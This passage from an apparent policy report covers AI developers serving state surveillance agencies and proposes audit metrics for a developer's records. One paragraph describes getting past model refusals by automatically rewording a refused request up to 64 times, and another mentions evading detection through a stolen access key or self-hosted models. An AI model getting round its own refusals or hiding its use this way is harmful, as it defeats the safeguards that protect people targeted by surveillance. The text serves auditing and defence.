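The trade data are weak evidence of how Chinese prices compare with other countries'. The median Chinese contract in Beraja and colleagues' data was worth $22.5 million, compared with $21.5 million for other countries' contracts. But the data included prices for only about 5% of deals and did not include how many cameras or licences each contract covered, so Chinese products could still have been much cheaper or more expensive for the same work.

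Sarah Graham of the Atlantic Council said on a Lawfare podcast in October 2025 that brokers and resellers may distort the price of hacking tools and could drive up costs. A customer that can no longer buy directly may have to pay one of these middlemen. An agency that downloads an open-weight model doesn't need a middleman, but it still has to pay to run the model.

#### Is it as hard to trace?

The substitute an agency chooses affects how much evidence it leaves. An agency that moves from one hosted model to another creates a new set of logs, and the two developers may share information, as OpenAI and Anthropic did about the Kenyan accounts. It could also conceal its identity by using someone else's account. Anthropic describes criminals who, for about three weeks, used an AI access key stolen from one victim to attack others. If the agency runs its own model, no developer has logs of its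 use.

Banning a state user can therefore make its later work harder to expose, which gives the developer a reason to save the evidence and warn potential victims when it closes the account. This risk is still a poor reason to leave the account open, because the developer would then be knowingly helping with the surveillance.

#### What follows if all of this is true

Even if a substitute is as good as the original in every respect, the substitution argument applies only to one vendor's decision when all the others keep selling. If ten companies each sell because the other nine would, each can be right that refusing alone would change nothing, but refusing together could still restrict the state's supply. The Stimson Center notes that NATO members often coordinated their restrictions on Turkey, which left it fewer equivalent suppliers. AI developers could coordinate by sharing information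 about banned agencies, but they cannot recall open-weight models that states already have.

Lasting restrictions can also encourage customers to become self-sufficient. The 1975–1978 US arms embargo spurred Turkey to build up its own arms industry, and over the following decades the share of equipment it bought abroad fell from 70% to 30%. The Stimson Center argues that narrow restrictions are less likely than broad ones to drive a buyer away. An AI developer might therefore do better to cut off one abusive police unit than a whole government, if it can keep the unit from using another ministry's account.

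Finally, the argument concerns only consequences, while the UN Guiding Principles also ask what a company itself contributes to the harm.

### What an auditor should ask a developer

Outsiders can estimate some of the inputs from published cases, but an auditor with access to a developer's records could do much better. Especially useful figures would be the number of state-linked bans, the time to detection, refusal rates on a fixed test, and the numbers of exceptions granted and customers refused.

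The number of *state-linked bans* means little without an estimate of how many state users the developer missed. Comparing two independent detection methods can provide one, much as ecologists estimate animal populations by catching, marking and releasing animals. Suppose, again with invented figures, that automatic screening finds 40 state-linked accounts, tips and investigations find 30, and 12 accounts appear on both lists. The second method found 12 of the first method's 40 accounts, or 30%. If it finds the same share of all such accounts, its 30 accounts imply a total of 100, so the developer found 58 and missed about 42. The true number missed would probably be higher, because a well-disguised account is likely to escape both methods. The auditor could also open test accounts that imitate a police unit and see how many the developer catches.

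For *time to detection*, the auditor should ask how long each account had been used for prohibited work before the ban, and how much of that work was finished. An average can mislead. If a developer catches one account after two days and another after 200, the average of 101 days describes neither. The average also omits accounts that the developer has never caught, so it makes detection look faster than it is. It would help to have separate figures for accounts used to build a system and accounts used to run one.

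*Refusal rates on a fixed test* show whether a model is improving, if the auditor keeps the questions secret. Liu and colleagues adapted Andrew Hall's scenarios into 96 requests, 12 in each of eight categories such as press censorship, surveillance and ethnic persecution, and had them translated into Chinese and French. An auditor could use a similar set in the languages of the developer's state customers. Some requests should change regularly to keep up with new methods. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and Neudert, 2026) does this for foreign propaganda. Its public test draws on more than 2,100 real operations and adds new claims every week.

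The auditor should also reword refused requests and try them again. If a model refused each attempt with an independent 90% probability, a user who tried ten wordings would have a 65% chance of getting at least one answer. Liu and colleagues used a program that tried up to 64 reworded versions of a refused request. In their preliminary results, the models that refused most often were not the hardest to get around. Quelle and colleagues found that some models toned down a false claim while complying, whereas others invented details that made it more harmful. The auditor should therefore grade the answers as well as count the refusals. The test should also include legitimate requests, such as the protest flyers that the Oversight Board asked for.

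The list of *exceptions granted* should give the type of agency, the country, the rule the developer relaxed and whether it can still monitor use. Governments will often want their names kept secret, so the auditor could check the contracts privately and publish totals, such as the number of police agencies in Not Free countries that are exempt from data retention.

To interpret the number of *customers refused*, the auditor also needs the number of applications and the reason for each refusal. A developer that turns away 50 ministries because it doesn't operate in their countries may not have examined any of their human rights records. NSO used to publish the share of new business that it rejected over human rights concerns, so commercial secrecy need not prevent developers from publishing a similar figure.

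None of the five figures measures how much work a customer recovers after a refusal or ban, although this was the most important input in the invented AI example. The auditor could ask the developer to check after three, six and twelve months whether the user has returned under another name, whether other companies have seen the same operation, and whether public tenders show the agency buying a replacement. Many of these checks will find nothing, and the auditor should record those as unknown, not as successes.
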